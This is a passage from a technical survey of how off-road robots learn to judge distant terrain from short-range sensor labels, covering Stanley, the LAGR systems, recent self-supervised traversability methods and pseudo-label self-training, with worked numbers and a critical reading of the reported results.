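Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle that decelerates at 5 metres per second squared needs about 12.5 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 24.5 metres from 35 mph. The longer distance was slightly more than the lasers' range, so driving at 35 mph required some evidence about the ground farther ahead.

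Using the camera only to control speed limited the harm from its mistakes. If it wrongly reported an obstacle, the vehicle slowed down unnecessarily. If it missed one, the vehicle approached too fast, but the lasers could still detect the obstacle at 22 metres, and the vehicle could steer around it. If there was no room to steer, braking over those 22 metres would still reduce the speed from 35 to about 11 mph. A camera that controlled the steering could have turned the vehicle off a good road because of a shadow, or towards an obstacle that matched the road's colour.

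The race also made it easy to avoid using the camera for steering. In *Stanley*, their paper on the whole vehicle, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain that DARPA supplied the approximate route, so the vehicle didn't need global path planning, and the race mainly tested how fast it could find the road and avoid obstacles. Dahlkamp and colleagues say they proved, by analyzing the log files after the race, that Stanley couldn't have driven fast enough to win without the camera system. This is strong evidence that long-range predictions can be valuable even when they affect only one decision, but weaker evidence about their accuracy, because the route and the lasers kept many possible errors from mattering.

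### Removing the effect of distance

The robots in Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), the DARPA off-road programme from the first section, needed to see far ahead to choose a route rather than to brake in time. They moved at no more than 1.2 metres per second, so they had plenty of time to stop. But they received only the coordinates of a goal and had to find their own way there, and a robot that saw only 12 metres ahead could follow a gap in the trees into a dead end. Long-range predictions were therefore useful only if they could change the robot's route.

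In *Deep Belief Net Learning in a Long-Range Vision System*, Hadsell, Erkan and colleagues (2008) acknowledged that colour-based learning had helped to win the Grand Challenge but called it inherently fragile, because shadows, terrain of a single colour and complex obstacles easily fool it. They wanted to use image windows large enough to contain a whole tree or the edge of a path. But distance matters much more with larger windows, because the pattern inside a large window depends on an object's apparent size, whereas the colour of a pixel doesn't.

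If an object is H metres tall and r metres away, its height in the image is about fH/r pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 400, a bush 1 metre tall is 50 pixels high at 8 metres and 10 pixels high at 40 metres. Geometry determines this relation exactly, so a predictor doesn't need to learn it from data.

The LAGR system built by Hadsell's group removed the effect with a "distance-normalized image pyramid". The software cut the image into horizontal bands, each centred on ground at a particular distance, and levelled the horizon. It then shrank the bands showing near ground more than those showing far ground, so that objects of the same size had about the same height in every band. Shrinking the 8-metre band by a factor of five makes the near bush 10 pixels high, like the far one. The version in Hadsell's thesis had seven bands. The nearest covered ground 4 to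 11 metres away and was shrunk by a factor of 6.7, while the farthest covered ground from 112 metres to the horizon and kept its original size.

The near images have to be shrunk because enlarging the far ones can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. The classifier therefore learns from images of nearby ground with about as much detail as it will get in the distance. Shrinking discards detail that would help classify nearby ground, but the stereo cameras already cover that area.

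Normalization works only as well as the distance estimates it uses. Beyond stereo range, the software inferred distance from a window's position in the image by fitting a plane to the nearby ground and assuming that it continued. For a camera 1 metre above flat ground, a point 25 metres away is 2.3 degrees below the horizon and a point 35 metres away is 1.6 degrees below it, so an error of less than a degree in the plane's tilt can change an obstacle's estimated distance by 10 metres. The NYU group reported on its project page that obstacles one of its systems placed at 25 metres in one frame could appear at 35 metres in the next. If the ground rises or falls in the distance, the system also chooses the wrong scale, and the bush is again the wrong size for the classifier.

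The pyramid removes only the effect of distance on apparent size. A separate step reduces the effect of hard shadows by adjusting each pixel's brightness relative to its surroundings. Haze and loss of texture remain, and no equally simple formula corrects for them.

### Cleaning the labels from the stereo cameras

A near-to-far classifier learns from the labels its trusted short-range sensor provides, including wrong ones, and then applies what it learned to distant ground the sensor hasn't measured. Hadsell found that small changes in the data or labels could dramatically alter the real-time training.

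Stereo vision finds distances by matching points between two images. Repeating patterns such as fence posts and tall grass can cause false matches, and smooth or glaring surfaces may have no points to match. Even when the distances are correct, the software still has to decide what counts as an obstacle. The simplest rule labels anything far enough above a flat ground plane as an obstacle, so it mislabels the far side of a gentle hill.

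Hadsell's system therefore fitted up to three planes to the nearby ground. After finding the plane that best matched the measured points, it removed the points close to that plane and fitted another to the rest, so a road and a raised pavement could each have their own plane. It then divided the image into small regions and calculated the mean and variance of the points' distances from the nearest plane. A region somewhat above the plane but with very little variation was probably a smooth hillside, and one close to the plane with more variation was possibly tall grass. The system relabelled both as passable.

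It also replaced the usual two categories, ground and obstacle, with five. Two high-confidence categories were for windows that contained almost only ground or almost only obstacle, and two weaker ones were for mixed windows. The fifth was for windows centred on the foot of an obstacle. The foot is easy to recognize and lies on the ground, so the software can calculate its distance from its position in the image. The same calculation would place a treetop much too far away, at the distance of ground that appears at the same position in the image.

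Cleaning the labels matters most when the errors depend on appearance. Suppose stereo vision mislabels a random fifth of all grass windows as obstacles. A classifier trained on many such windows learns that grass is an obstacle with probability 0.2 and still classifies all of it as passable. If the sensor instead mislabels every window of tall, dry grass, the classifier learns that such grass is an obstacle and marks every dry meadow as impassable, up to the horizon. Collecting more labels from the same sensor makes the classifier more confident in this mistake.

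### Carrying labels back to earlier views

Normalization makes distant objects look more like near ones, but the robot can also obtain labels for some distant views. When a bush is 30 metres away, the system stores the window containing it, along with its estimated location on the ground. A few seconds later, at 10 metres, the robot is close enough for stereo vision to label that location, and the system gives the stored window the same label. The classifier can then train on the distant view.

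Hadsell and colleagues called this label propagation. Their software stored the windows in a quad-tree, a data structure that repeatedly divides the map into four so that everything near a given point can be found quickly. Stereo vision sometimes gives the same location different labels at different times. According to the group's slides, the system then used the fraction of each label as its probability. If four of five labels at a spot were "obstacle", every stored view of that spot received an obstacle probability of 0.8.

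Unlike a rescaled image, the stored view contains the haze, blurred texture and unfamiliar lighting of a distant scene, so the classifier can learn how they change the appearance of a bush. The labelled region now includes some distant windows, so for terrain like the ground the robot has already crossed, the classifier depends less on the assumption that an appearance means the same thing at every distance. Lookingbill and colleagues used a related technique for following roads. They traced the motion of points backwards through the video to find earlier views of the same region at several scales.

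This method requires the robot to know accurately how it has moved. Otherwise, it attaches a bush's label to an earlier view of the path beside it. Hadsell and colleagues' slides mention a "desperate need" for better motion tracking to correct positioning errors. The robot must also approach the places it has seen from far away. If the classifier mistakes a distant path for scrub and the planner avoids it, the stereo cameras never get close enough to correct the label. This is another case of selective labels, because the robot's choice of route determines which places get labelled.

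Hadsell's thesis also uses pairs of views to train a neural network that describes image windows. She collected about 1.8 million windows and matched 2.6 million pairs that showed the same place under different conditions, such as a different distance or lighting. The network learned to give the two windows in each pair similar descriptions and unrelated windows different ones. This training needed no labels for what the windows showed. It taught the network to ignore changes in viewpoint, so a description learned nearby was more likely to remain valid far away.

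Nava and colleagues later generalized the approach by training a model to predict a short-range sensor's future readings from the current camera image. The sensor might measure only whether something is directly in front of the robot. The robot's recorded motion is used to match each reading to earlier images of the same spot. Since 2023, work on off-road robots has extended this idea to measurements of the robot's physical interaction with the ground as it drives.

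### Training on every frame

Stanley and the LAGR robots both learned while they drove, so they needed a weaker assumption of constant meaning. The classifier's rule only had to hold for both the ground within 12 metres and the ground beyond it on the same day, rather than for every forest and desert.

Hadsell divided the LAGR system into two parts so that it could learn quickly. The first was a network that converted each window into 100 numbers. She trained it beforehand on recordings from 130 varied drives and left it unchanged on the robot. The second was a set of simple classifiers, one for each of the five categories, which retrained on every frame. Each calculated

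q = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the window's description, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The result q is the estimated probability that the window belongs to the category. If p is the probability given by the stereo label, each training step changes the weights by

Δw = η (p − q) x,

where η is a small number that controls the speed of learning. For instance, if stereo vision is certain that a window shows an obstacle (p = 1) but the classifier gives it a probability of 0.3, the weights move by 0.7ηx. Every similar window now gets a higher obstacle probability, whether it lies at 6 metres or 60. A second term pulled the weights back towards default values learned over many types of terrain, which kept a few odd frames from overwriting everything learned before. One full cycle of labelling, training and classification took about half a second.

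Frequent retraining can cause a robot to forget. On an open lawn, perhaps 98% of the labelled windows show ground, so a classifier that calls everything passable is wrong only 2% of the time, but it would be useless when the robot reached the trees. The system prevented this by storing recent examples of each category in a separate buffer of up to 1,000 windows and training on all the buffers together. It deleted examples after 20 steps to avoid training on terrain it had left behind.

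Balancing the categories also distorts the classifier's probabilities. In a two-category version with equal numbers of ground and obstacle windows in the buffers, the classifier trains as if obstacles were as common as ground. If obstacles make up only 2% of the windows the robot encounters, the classifier overstates their odds by a factor of 49. This is the label shift described in the first section, introduced deliberately. It is often reasonable for a robot, since a detour is usually less harmful than a collision, but the outputs should then be used as scores for comparing routes, not as literal probabilities.

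### How accurate the predictions were, and at what distance

Hadsell and colleagues reported that the 2007 system's classifier was wrong 52.23% of the time with random weights and no learning on the robot, about what guessing would give. With default weights averaged over many earlier drives, the error was 32.06%. When the system also learned as it drove, the error fell to 15.14%. Adapting to the current terrain therefore removed more than half of the errors left by the default weights.

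These figures compare the classifier with stereo labels, so they cover only ground within stereo range. They support the value of adaptation but don't measure extrapolation to 30 or 40 metres, which was the purpose of the system. Even within stereo range, every stereo mistake counts as correct, so a classifier that rightly identified tall grass as passable would score lower wherever the stereo label was "obstacle".

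Hadsell's thesis includes a better test. A person examined 160 frames from 25 recorded drives and drew lines along the bases of obstacles and the edges of other dangerous areas. Everything from the bottom of the image up to the first line counted as passable. Hadsell then reduced the classifier's five categories to two and compared its output with the drawings.

The error depended strongly on how the system described each window. The simplest method, which compared windows with 100 typical image patches, had an error of 19.37%, and a network trained only to reproduce stereo labels had an error of 12.36%. A network trained on matched pairs of views had an error of 8.99%, and brief additional training on stereo labels reduced this to 7.86%, the best result. The order of the last two stages seems to matter. Stereo labels come only from nearby ground, so training on them alone does nothing to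 preserve features that become important elsewhere. Hadsell's own explanation for the stereo-only network's higher error was that the test frames were more varied than the training data.

Learning on the robot helped in this test too. When Hadsell fixed the online classifier's weights at their default values, one of the two best systems had an error of 12.64%, compared with about 8% when the weights could adapt. The improvement was smaller than in the 2007 figures, but the test was more independent because a person supplied the labels.

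The stereo labels were less accurate overall than the classifier that learned from them. This fits the earlier example of random errors cancelling out, but the way the test was made may also explain part of the difference. The person who labelled the frames saw only the image, as the classifier did, while stereo vision used measured shape. Hadsell makes a similar point. If a low log hidden by grass looked passable in the image, the person and the classifier could both wrongly label it passable.

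The test also averages over whole frames, which makes it a limited measure of long-range accuracy. On flat ground, a point's position below the horizon is inversely proportional to its distance, so two thirds of the image rows that show ground more than 4 metres away show ground nearer than 12 metres. A classifier could do well on those rows and poorly beyond 12 metres and still have a fairly low average error. *Learning long‐range vision for autonomous off‐road driving* (Hadsell, Ben and colleagues, 2009) reports that the final system detected obstacles and paths from 5 to more than 100 metres away, but the thesis's 7.86% isn't an estimate of its error at 100 metres. Reporting the error separately for each range of distances would have given that estimate, and withholding the labels beyond 8 metres would have allowed a similar check without a human (a later section covers tests of this kind).

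Hadsell and colleagues' slides show the classifier mislabelling an overexposed part of an image, misjudging terrain because of a poor estimate of the ground plane, and changing its output erratically because its short-term memory was inadequate. Hadsell also describes the central assumption failing when a distant area looked very different from the ground nearby. The classifier could mislabel that area, then correct itself after seeing something similar at close range, but by then the robot might already have chosen the wrong route.

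### Using the predictions to drive

The LAGR system relied on distant predictions to choose a route, but not to avoid collisions. In NYU's second version, the long-range detector sometimes delayed the robot's reactions by half a second, which together with other delays caused it to hit obstacles. Later versions therefore used a separate stereo system to avoid collisions. It looked only 5 metres ahead and ran up to ten times a second, while the slower long-range classifier handled planning. As with Stanley, the trusted short-range sensor could keep the robot from hitting an obstacle that the long-range predictions had missed.

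The planner also let later frames correct earlier classifications. Each map cell accumulated the probabilities from successive frames, and distant observations counted for less. The cells grew with distance, from 20 centimetres deep near the robot to 25 metres deep at a range of 200 metres, because the direction of a distant tree is much easier to determine from a single image than its distance. A planner can tolerate a large error in the tree's range if it only has to choose whether to go left or right of it.

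Hadsell tested the whole system on four courses:

| Course | Seconds without long-range vision | Seconds with it | Rescues without | Rescues with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow path through scrub | 321 | 155.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Wide path beside a dead end | 196.1 | 142.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Route between clearings | 123.7 | 108.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Route around tall grass | 503.8 | 254.2 | 1 | 0 |

Total time fell from about 19 minutes to 11. The improvement was largest where the robot had to avoid an obstacle or dead end that it couldn't see from nearby, and smallest on the third course, where both systems took similar routes. One would expect this pattern if the distant predictions were accurate enough to guide the planner.

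The comparison still overstates how much of the gain came from extrapolation. On the first three courses, the robot without long-range vision could detect obstacles only within 5 metres, although the stereo cameras were usable to about 12 metres. Some of the gain could therefore have come from seeing the ground between 5 and 12 metres, where stereo labels were available. On the fourth course, Hadsell compared her system with the programme's standard software, which used stereo vision to 10 metres and had a different planner. In 2006, NYU's first system, which had no long-range learning, had already driven 2.5 times as fast as the standard software.

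## How off-road robots learn from their own driving, and where this fails

The LAGR robots judged nearby ground by its shape, which doesn't reveal whether tall grass will bend or flat mud will hold a wheel. A robot can find out by driving over the grass or mud. Many systems built since 2023 estimate traversability, which is how easily and safely a particular robot can cross a piece of ground. They use the robot's driving experience as a trusted signal, often together with a laser scanner.

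### Labels from wheels, motion sensors and lasers

The simplest label comes from the robot's own path. In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) use recordings of a vehicle's position to work out which strip of ground the wheels covered in the two seconds after each image. Their software then finds that strip in the image and labels it passable. The LAGR robots also used label propagation, but their labels came from stereo cameras instead of the wheels' path.

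A path shows that the robot got across, but not how hard it was. The COTRATE system, which Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, describe, adds this from the robot's motion sensors and motors. A small network compresses each short stretch of readings into a vector of 16 numbers. An operator first drives for five minutes on smooth, easy ground, and the average of those vectors becomes a reference r. Later ground that produces a vector p gets the score

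T = (r · p) / (|r| |p|),

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ground that feels like the reference scores close to 1, and the software attaches the score to the matching part of an earlier image.

The signal used for labelling affects which routes the robot prefers. Hindel and colleagues compared routes planned for Spot, a four-legged robot, in one test area. Routes based on the combined score had an effort of 3.28, compared with 6.53 for labels from vibration alone and 6.18 for labels from the gap between commanded and actual motion. They calculated effort from the average motor current on each type of terrain, so the test favours labels that track energy use. Even so, labels from raw motor torque did worst, at 7.98, because torque is very noisy over short periods. A robot carrying fragile equipment might still be better off with the vibration labels.

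A robot can also use laser scans to label ground it never touches. *Learning-on-the-Drive* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes ALTER, a system built for a vehicle whose laser measurements became sparse and noisy beyond about 30 metres. ALTER combines several seconds of scans into a three-dimensional map and calculates the height, slope and flatness of everything in it. It then scores how hard each part would be to drive over, giving the worst score to anything at least a metre tall. It projects these scores into a camera image taken several seconds earlier, leaving out surfaces the camera couldn't have seen from its position at the time. Each image gains labels up to 100 metres away along the route the vehicle later took, all based on laser measurements taken from within 30 metres.

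### Pretrained features in place of colour

Stanley described each pixel by three colour values, and Hadsell trained her network on the LAGR robots' own recordings. Developers now usually start with a network already trained on a huge collection of ordinary images. FLINT uses DINOv3, which learned without human labels. DINOv3 divides an image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers. Bonilla and colleagues leave DINOv3 unchanged and train only a small classifier on these descriptions. The classifier has 197,633 adjustable weights, 0.9% as many as DINOv3.

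Chen and colleagues compared a pretrained network with the older approach, a simple classifier that used colour and texture. Both methods learned from laser labels for 45 seconds in a new environment. The researchers then scored them against human labels using intersection over union (IoU), the area where prediction and label agree divided by the area that either covers, averaged over three terrain classes. Beyond 10 metres, the network scored 0.66 and the classifier 0.41. The classifier had trouble separating grass from trees of a similar colour. The comparison didn't isolate the effect of pretraining, and some of the difference probably came from the network's ability to use a larger part of the image.

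### Undriven ground is unknown, not bad

A robot that drives safely collects labels only for ground it could cross. The rest of each image contains trees and ditches, but also plenty of passable ground that the robot had no reason to visit. Training a classifier to treat all undriven ground as impassable therefore gives it many false labels.

Positive-unlabelled learning treats the unlabelled ground as a mixture of passable and impassable patches. Let π be the share of it that is passable, M the share of driven patches that the classifier wrongly calls impassable, and U the share of unlabelled patches that it calls passable. If the driven patches are a random sample of passable ground, the classifier also recognizes a share 1 − M of the passable patches in the mixture. These make up π(1 − M) of all unlabelled patches. Any others that it calls passable must be mistakes, so

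error rate = πM + U − π(1 − M).

Suppose that π = 0.6, M = 0.1 and U = 0.58. The classifier misses 6% of all patches because it wrongly calls them impassable, and another 0.58 − 0.54 = 4% are impassable patches that it calls passable. The total error is 10%, calculated without a single negative label. For training, the same formula holds with an average loss in place of each error rate:

R(f) = π E_driven[ℓ(f(x), +1)] + E_unlabelled[ℓ(f(x), −1)] − π E_driven[ℓ(f(x), −1)].

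Here f(x) is the classifier's output for a patch x, ℓ is the loss, E is an average over the named group, and +1 and −1 stand for passable and impassable.

The formula requires a value for π, which the driving data don't provide. It also assumes that the driven patches are typical of passable ground, but drivers prefer tracks. Suppose the classifier recognizes 90% of driven patches but only 70% of all passable ground. With U still at 0.58, impassable patches called passable make up 0.58 − 0.42 = 16% of all patches, four times the formula's estimate of 4%. The classifier would treat 40% of the impassable ground as passable, while the formula would put that figure at only 10%.

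Bonilla and colleagues measured the effect of labels that stop at the edge of the driven strip. They trained three classifiers on about 104,000 images from the same recordings of an all-terrain vehicle (ATV). For the first, they labelled the strip passable and took negative examples from outside a margin around it. For the second, they grouped patches with similar visual features and labelled each group by its overlap with the strip. For the third, they used an image-segmentation network to divide the scene into regions such as "grass" and "dirt trail", and labelled a whole region passable if the strip covered at least 5% of it. Here they always labelled sky as negative and left other undriven regions unlabelled. They trained a fourth classifier on human labels.

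They first scored all four on RELLIS-3D, a public set of human-labeled off-road images that none of the four had trained on. A Husky, a small wheeled robot, then drove the same route with each.

| Training labels | AUC on RELLIS-3D | Interventions on the route | Autonomous driving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Driven strip only | 0.639 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Groups of similar patches | 0.948 | 3 | 97.7% |
| Whole image regions | 0.956 | 3 | 99.0% |
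| Human labels | 0.985 | 7 | 96.3% |

The classifier trained on the strip alone ranked patches only slightly better than chance. Extending the labels to similar ground removed most of the error, a difference large enough to be convincing.

The comparison with human labels is much less certain. Human labels came first offline, on RELLIS-3D, but third on the route, although Bonilla and colleagues conclude that the offline and field rankings agree. They also conclude that labels from driving outperformed human labels on the robot, but each classifier drove the route only once, on one day. If two equally good classifiers needed ten interventions between them, a split at least as uneven as three to seven would happen about a third of the time. The training sets also differed, because the human labels covered only about 3,000 images from other places.

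A laser can supply the missing negative labels. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the slope and the height of any step at each laser point. It takes the 80th percentile of these values on the driven ground as the limit of what the vehicle normally handles, and lowers a point's score the further the point exceeds that limit. Points with very low scores become negative examples, so the robot can label a ditch without driving into it. The positive and negative points then guide a segmentation network that labels the whole image.

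On RELLIS-3D, these automatic labels had an IoU of 0.879 with human labels, compared with 0.803 for an earlier method guided only by the driven path. On KITTI-360, a set of urban driving images, the scores were 0.883 and 0.848. The negative labels are still incomplete because a laser measures only shape. A puddle or a flower bed can be as flat as a road, and tall grass that would bend under a wheel can look like a wall.

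### Labels that fit only one vehicle

Whether ground is passable depends on the vehicle. Hindel and colleagues drove Spot and a Husky through the same kind of forest. The Husky rolled over low branches with little effort, while Spot's legs got stuck. COTRATE therefore gave the forest a medium score for the Husky and a low one for Spot. The Husky's planner then chose a shortcut through the trees, while Spot's chose a gravel route around them. Each set of labels was right for its own robot, but Spot would have got into trouble if it had used the Husky's.

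Using one robot's model on another does less harm on terrain that affects both robots similarly. When Spot planned with a model trained only on the Husky's experience, its routes took 20% more effort in one test area and 34% more in another than with its own model. When the Husky used Spot's model, its routes took 9% more effort in one test area and slightly less in the other. Further training on a robot's own forest data corrected the preferences carried over from the other robot, but the new robot must drive on that terrain to collect the data.

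FLINT has the same weakness. Bonilla and colleagues warn that a robot able to crush brush will label brush as passable for a smaller robot that can't. In their field test, the labels came from the ATV and the Husky drove the route, yet they credit the result to labels from the platform that used them. In one of their examples of an intervention, the robot was heading into high grass. Labels from a larger vehicle would be expected to cause this kind of mistake, but one example can't establish that they did.

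### Forgetting earlier terrain

Each update that adapts a robot to new ground also changes the weights that encoded earlier terrain. Hindel and colleagues trained COTRATE on 11 terrains one after another, from asphalt to fine gravel, and then tested it on all of them. Its IoU was 7.98% without protection against forgetting, and 32.51% with retraining on stored examples from earlier terrain.

Storing examples takes little memory when the pretrained network never changes, because the robot can keep descriptions of patches instead of whole images. COTRATE stores only 200 and chooses them to be as different from one another as possible. The robot has to rehearse these examples often. Rehearsing at every tenth training step instead of every step cut the complete system's score from 33.23% to 15.97%. Training on all the terrains together gave 41.56%, so rehearsal didn't recover everything that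 was lost by learning the terrains in sequence.

To limit forgetting, ALTER keeps several classifiers, each trained in a different setting, and uses the one whose training images best match the current images. Chen and colleagues tested this on drives from forest to dry hills, starting with one classifier for each setting. In the first 15 seconds after the scene changed, the IoU beyond 10 metres was 0.64 with this selection and 0.39 with a single classifier that kept adapting. On the reverse journey, the scores were 0.64 and 0.51. The method depends on recognizing an old setting when the robot returns to it, which is harder if the season has changed.

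### When a sensor fails

Mud on a camera lens first causes wrong predictions and then corrupts the classifier's training. While the lens is covered, the laser keeps supplying correct labels, and the classifier learns to attach them to images that show nothing. The classifier can therefore keep making errors after the lens is cleaned.

Chen and colleagues simulated this by removing the camera images for 20 to 50 seconds at a time. On the forest drive, a classifier that kept training during the gaps had an IoU of 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the laser alone. On the hills, the classifier scored 0.38 and the laser 0.55. The full system avoided most of the harm by checking whether new images resembled its training data and whether its recent predictions had matched the laser labels. If either check failed, it used the laser instead. The full system scored 0.52 in the forest and 0.65 on the hills.

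The laser worked throughout this test. If it became dirty or misaligned, it would give the classifier wrong labels, and a classifier that had learned the errors would still match those labels and pass the second check. The system would also fall back on the faulty laser whenever it rated the camera as unreliable. ALTER also uses the laser to track the vehicle's movement, so a fault could put some labels on the wrong part of the image. Detecting such a fault requires a signal that doesn't depend on the laser, such as a wheel slipping on ground the system had rated as easy.

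### Filling gaps in the map

Even with working sensors, a vehicle at speed has only partial measurements of the ground ahead. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to complete the map. The training software builds a fuller map from scans before and after each moment, and the network learns to predict it from the earlier scans alone. It also learns from about four hours of expert driving, by adjusting the penalty assigned to ground until the route to a goal with the lowest total penalty resembles the one the driver took. Ground that the planner would have used but the driver avoided gets a higher penalty, so the driving provides a kind of negative label.

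Triest and colleagues checked the completed maps, which reach about 50 metres from the vehicle in each direction, against fuller maps from places held out of training. Learning to complete the map brought planned routes 21% closer to the expert's in held-out parts of the main site and 9% closer at a second site. The team then drove an ATV around a snowy 1.4-kilometre course.

| Method on the course | Interventions | Collisions among them | Average speed (m/s) |
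|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small network without map completion | 4 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Completed map with a hand-designed cost rule | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| TravSUITE using average costs | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| TravSUITE using cautious costs | 1 | 0 | 4.49 |

The cautious version predicts a range of possible costs for each piece of ground and plans using the average of the worst ones. If a patch has a 90% chance of costing 1 and a 10% chance of costing 10, its average cost is 1.9, but the average over the worst fifth of outcomes is 5.5. This made the ATV steer around traffic cones, which were absent from its training data. When it used the average over all outcomes, it planned a route straight through them.

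Triest and colleagues report 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving than with the small network that didn't complete the map. Interventions fell from four to one, a reduction of 75%. The 80% figure appears to count the collision twice, as a collision and as an intervention, so errors fall from five to one. The 5% matches the rise in top speed, while average speed rose by 4%. The hand-designed rule also needed only one intervention and drove faster than the cautious version, though it hit an obstacle. Each method apparently had only one run, so the results give some support to map completion but are too few to rank the three methods that used it.

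### Checking predictions beyond the sensors

Chen and colleagues tested ALTER's distant predictions directly, but only on images that people had labelled by how desirable the terrain looked. The network scored 0.66, compared with 0.46 for current laser scans and 0.57 for the network's own training labels. As in Hadsell's similar result, both the people and the classifier judged the terrain by its appearance. The scores combine everything beyond 10 metres, so they don't give an error rate for 50 or 100 metres, and no vehicle used the predictions to drive.

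*Far-Field Image-Based Traversability Mapping for A Priori Unknown Natural Environments*, by Fahnestock, Fuentes and colleagues, describes FITAM, a system that predicts an approximate map instead of labelling pixels. FITAM divides the ground from 25 to 100 metres away into bins by direction and distance. For each vertical slice of the camera image, it predicts how fast the robot could travel in each bin along that direction. It therefore doesn't need an exact distance for every object, and it doesn't have to assume, as the LAGR software did, that the ground is flat. The training labels come from maps that the robot built from images and laser scans as it drove through the area.

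Fahnestock and colleagues trained FITAM on 12 minutes of summer driving and tested it months later, in autumn, on another route in the same area. The robot had to notice a distant road instead of heading straight for its goal through the forest. Over three runs, it needed one intervention in total and averaged 329 seconds per run. Without FITAM's predictions about distant terrain, it needed 19 interventions over three runs and averaged 615 seconds.

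They also compared the predictions for ground 43 to 64 metres away with the system's own map of that ground. On the test route, the AUC was 0.94 in summer but only 0.63 in autumn and 0.74 in winter. A version that learned its visual features from scratch scored 0.97, 0.60 and 0.67, so pretraining gave modest protection against the change of season. The robot drove well in autumn despite the low AUC. One likely reason is that the task depended on finding a single road, and the planner combined many predictions and ignored the least certain. The driving test shows the predictions were useful on this route, but the AUC is better evidence of how far to trust the rest of the distant map.

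A simulation made it possible to separate the causes of error. Across 18,400 routes, FITAM reduced travel time by an average of 19.1% compared with a planner that had no distant predictions. A version of NYU's 2007 method, extended to 100 metres and without learning during the drive, reduced it by 0.8%. Replacing FITAM's predictions with the correct label for every bin raised the reduction only to 19.2%, while a perfect view out to 100 metres gave 24.7%. In the simulator, nearly all of the gap between FITAM and the perfect view therefore came from the coarse bins. The number of directions mattered more than the number of distance bins, since using four directions instead of 32 halved the reduction, from 19.0% to 9.5%. Using one distance bin instead of ten lowered it from 20.2% to 15.5%.

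*Long Range Navigator (LRN)*, by Schmittle, Baijal and colleagues, predicts only which directions are promising. Its training labels come from videos that people record while walking. Software plays each video backwards, tracks the ground at the walker's feet until it disappears from view, and labels the place where it disappears as an opening worth heading for. The trained network scores each heading by how open it looks, and the robot multiplies this score by two factors, one favouring headings near the goal and the other favouring its previous choice. For example, if the direct heading scores 0.1 for openness and 1 for the goal, and a gap to the left scores 0.8 and 0.5, the gap wins by 0.4 to 0.1 before the robot applies the factor for its previous choice.

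Schmittle and colleagues compared these predictions with openings that people had marked in images, and then had robots use the predictions to navigate. The first test measures agreement with human judgement, and neither test included measurements of the distant ground. The Spot robot's local map reached only 8 metres, and on one course a wall hid a goal 60 metres away. Using the predictions, Spot completed all 15 runs without an intervention, while each of the three alternative methods needed some. On the course where a hedge blocked the direct line, it travelled farther than a robot that headed straight for the goal, because it kept changing direction.

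In one run towards a point 660 metres away, long-range predictions from an early version, trained on human labels, led a larger vehicle along a safer route but did not save time. It drove 1,435 metres in 289 seconds without intervention. The vehicle that headed straight for the goal drove 942 metres in 247 seconds, but needed one intervention after wedging itself into dense trees beside a ditch.

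## Spreading labels outward with the model's own predictions

The robots in the last two sections got labels for distant ground by driving to it, but in many problems nobody can collect labels in the target region. Developers can then train a model on its own predictions (self-training), using those predictions as "pseudo-labels". Pseudo-labels add no new measurements, so self-training helps only if the arrangement of the unlabelled inputs shows which predictions are wrong.

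The usual algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled cases.
2. Use the model to predict labels for unlabelled cases.
3. Keep the predictions with the highest confidence.
4. Retrain on the labelled and pseudo-labelled cases together, then return to step 2.

For step 3, many developers keep every prediction whose confidence is above a fixed threshold. *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) gives 0.95 as an example and notes that several studies found this effective.

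### Why confidence is a poor filter

A confidence filter works when most of a model's errors have low confidence, but systematic errors often have high confidence. In the earlier example of a robot on a brown track, a classifier that uses only colour gives every brown window a 95% chance of being track, including those farther ahead, where 40% of brown windows show rock. A threshold of 0.95 therefore keeps all the wrong labels along with the right ones. Retraining on these labels makes the classifier more confident that brown windows are track, but no more accurate.

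*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels "confirmation bias". One remedy it describes is to include a minimum number of cases with true labels in every training batch. This helps keep the model accurate in the labelled region but can't correct systematic errors outside it.

### Five small shifts and one large one

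Suppose each input is a number. Class 0 fills the interval from −1.5 to −0.5, class 1 fills the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, and the two are equally common. A model trained on labelled cases puts its threshold at 0. Both classes then shift right by 0.4, five times. After each shift, the model labels the new inputs and retrains on those labels, which puts the threshold halfway between the two groups.

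| Total shift | Class 0 | Class 1 | Threshold used for labelling | Threshold after retraining |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | −1.1 to −0.1 | 0.9 to 1.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | −0.7 to 0.3 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 1.7 to 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 2.1 to 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Every pseudo-label is correct, because each move is smaller than the gap of 0.5 between the threshold and the nearest case.

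Now suppose the classes move by 2 all at once. Both lie above the old threshold of 0, so the model assigns every case to class 1 and its accuracy is 50%. Every pseudo-label is then "class 1", and retraining on these labels preserves the error. A confidence filter can't prevent this, because class 0 now fills exactly the interval that class 1 used to fill, so its cases get the same confidence that class 1 cases got before the move.

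An input of 1 belongs to class 1 at the start and to class 0 at the end, so the relation between input and label has changed. Reweighting can't follow this change, but small steps allowed the model to follow it using only unlabelled inputs and the assumption that the classes move gradually.

Retraining can even correct some mistakes. After a single move of 0.6, class 0 runs from −0.9 to 0.1, and the old threshold at 0 mislabels the tenth of its cases that lie above it. Fitting only the pseudo-labels would leave the threshold there, but a learner whose objective also rewards a wide margin would move it into the empty space between 0.1 and 1.1, even though this contradicts a few pseudo-labels. The new threshold would separate the true classes perfectly.

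### The guarantee for gradual self-training

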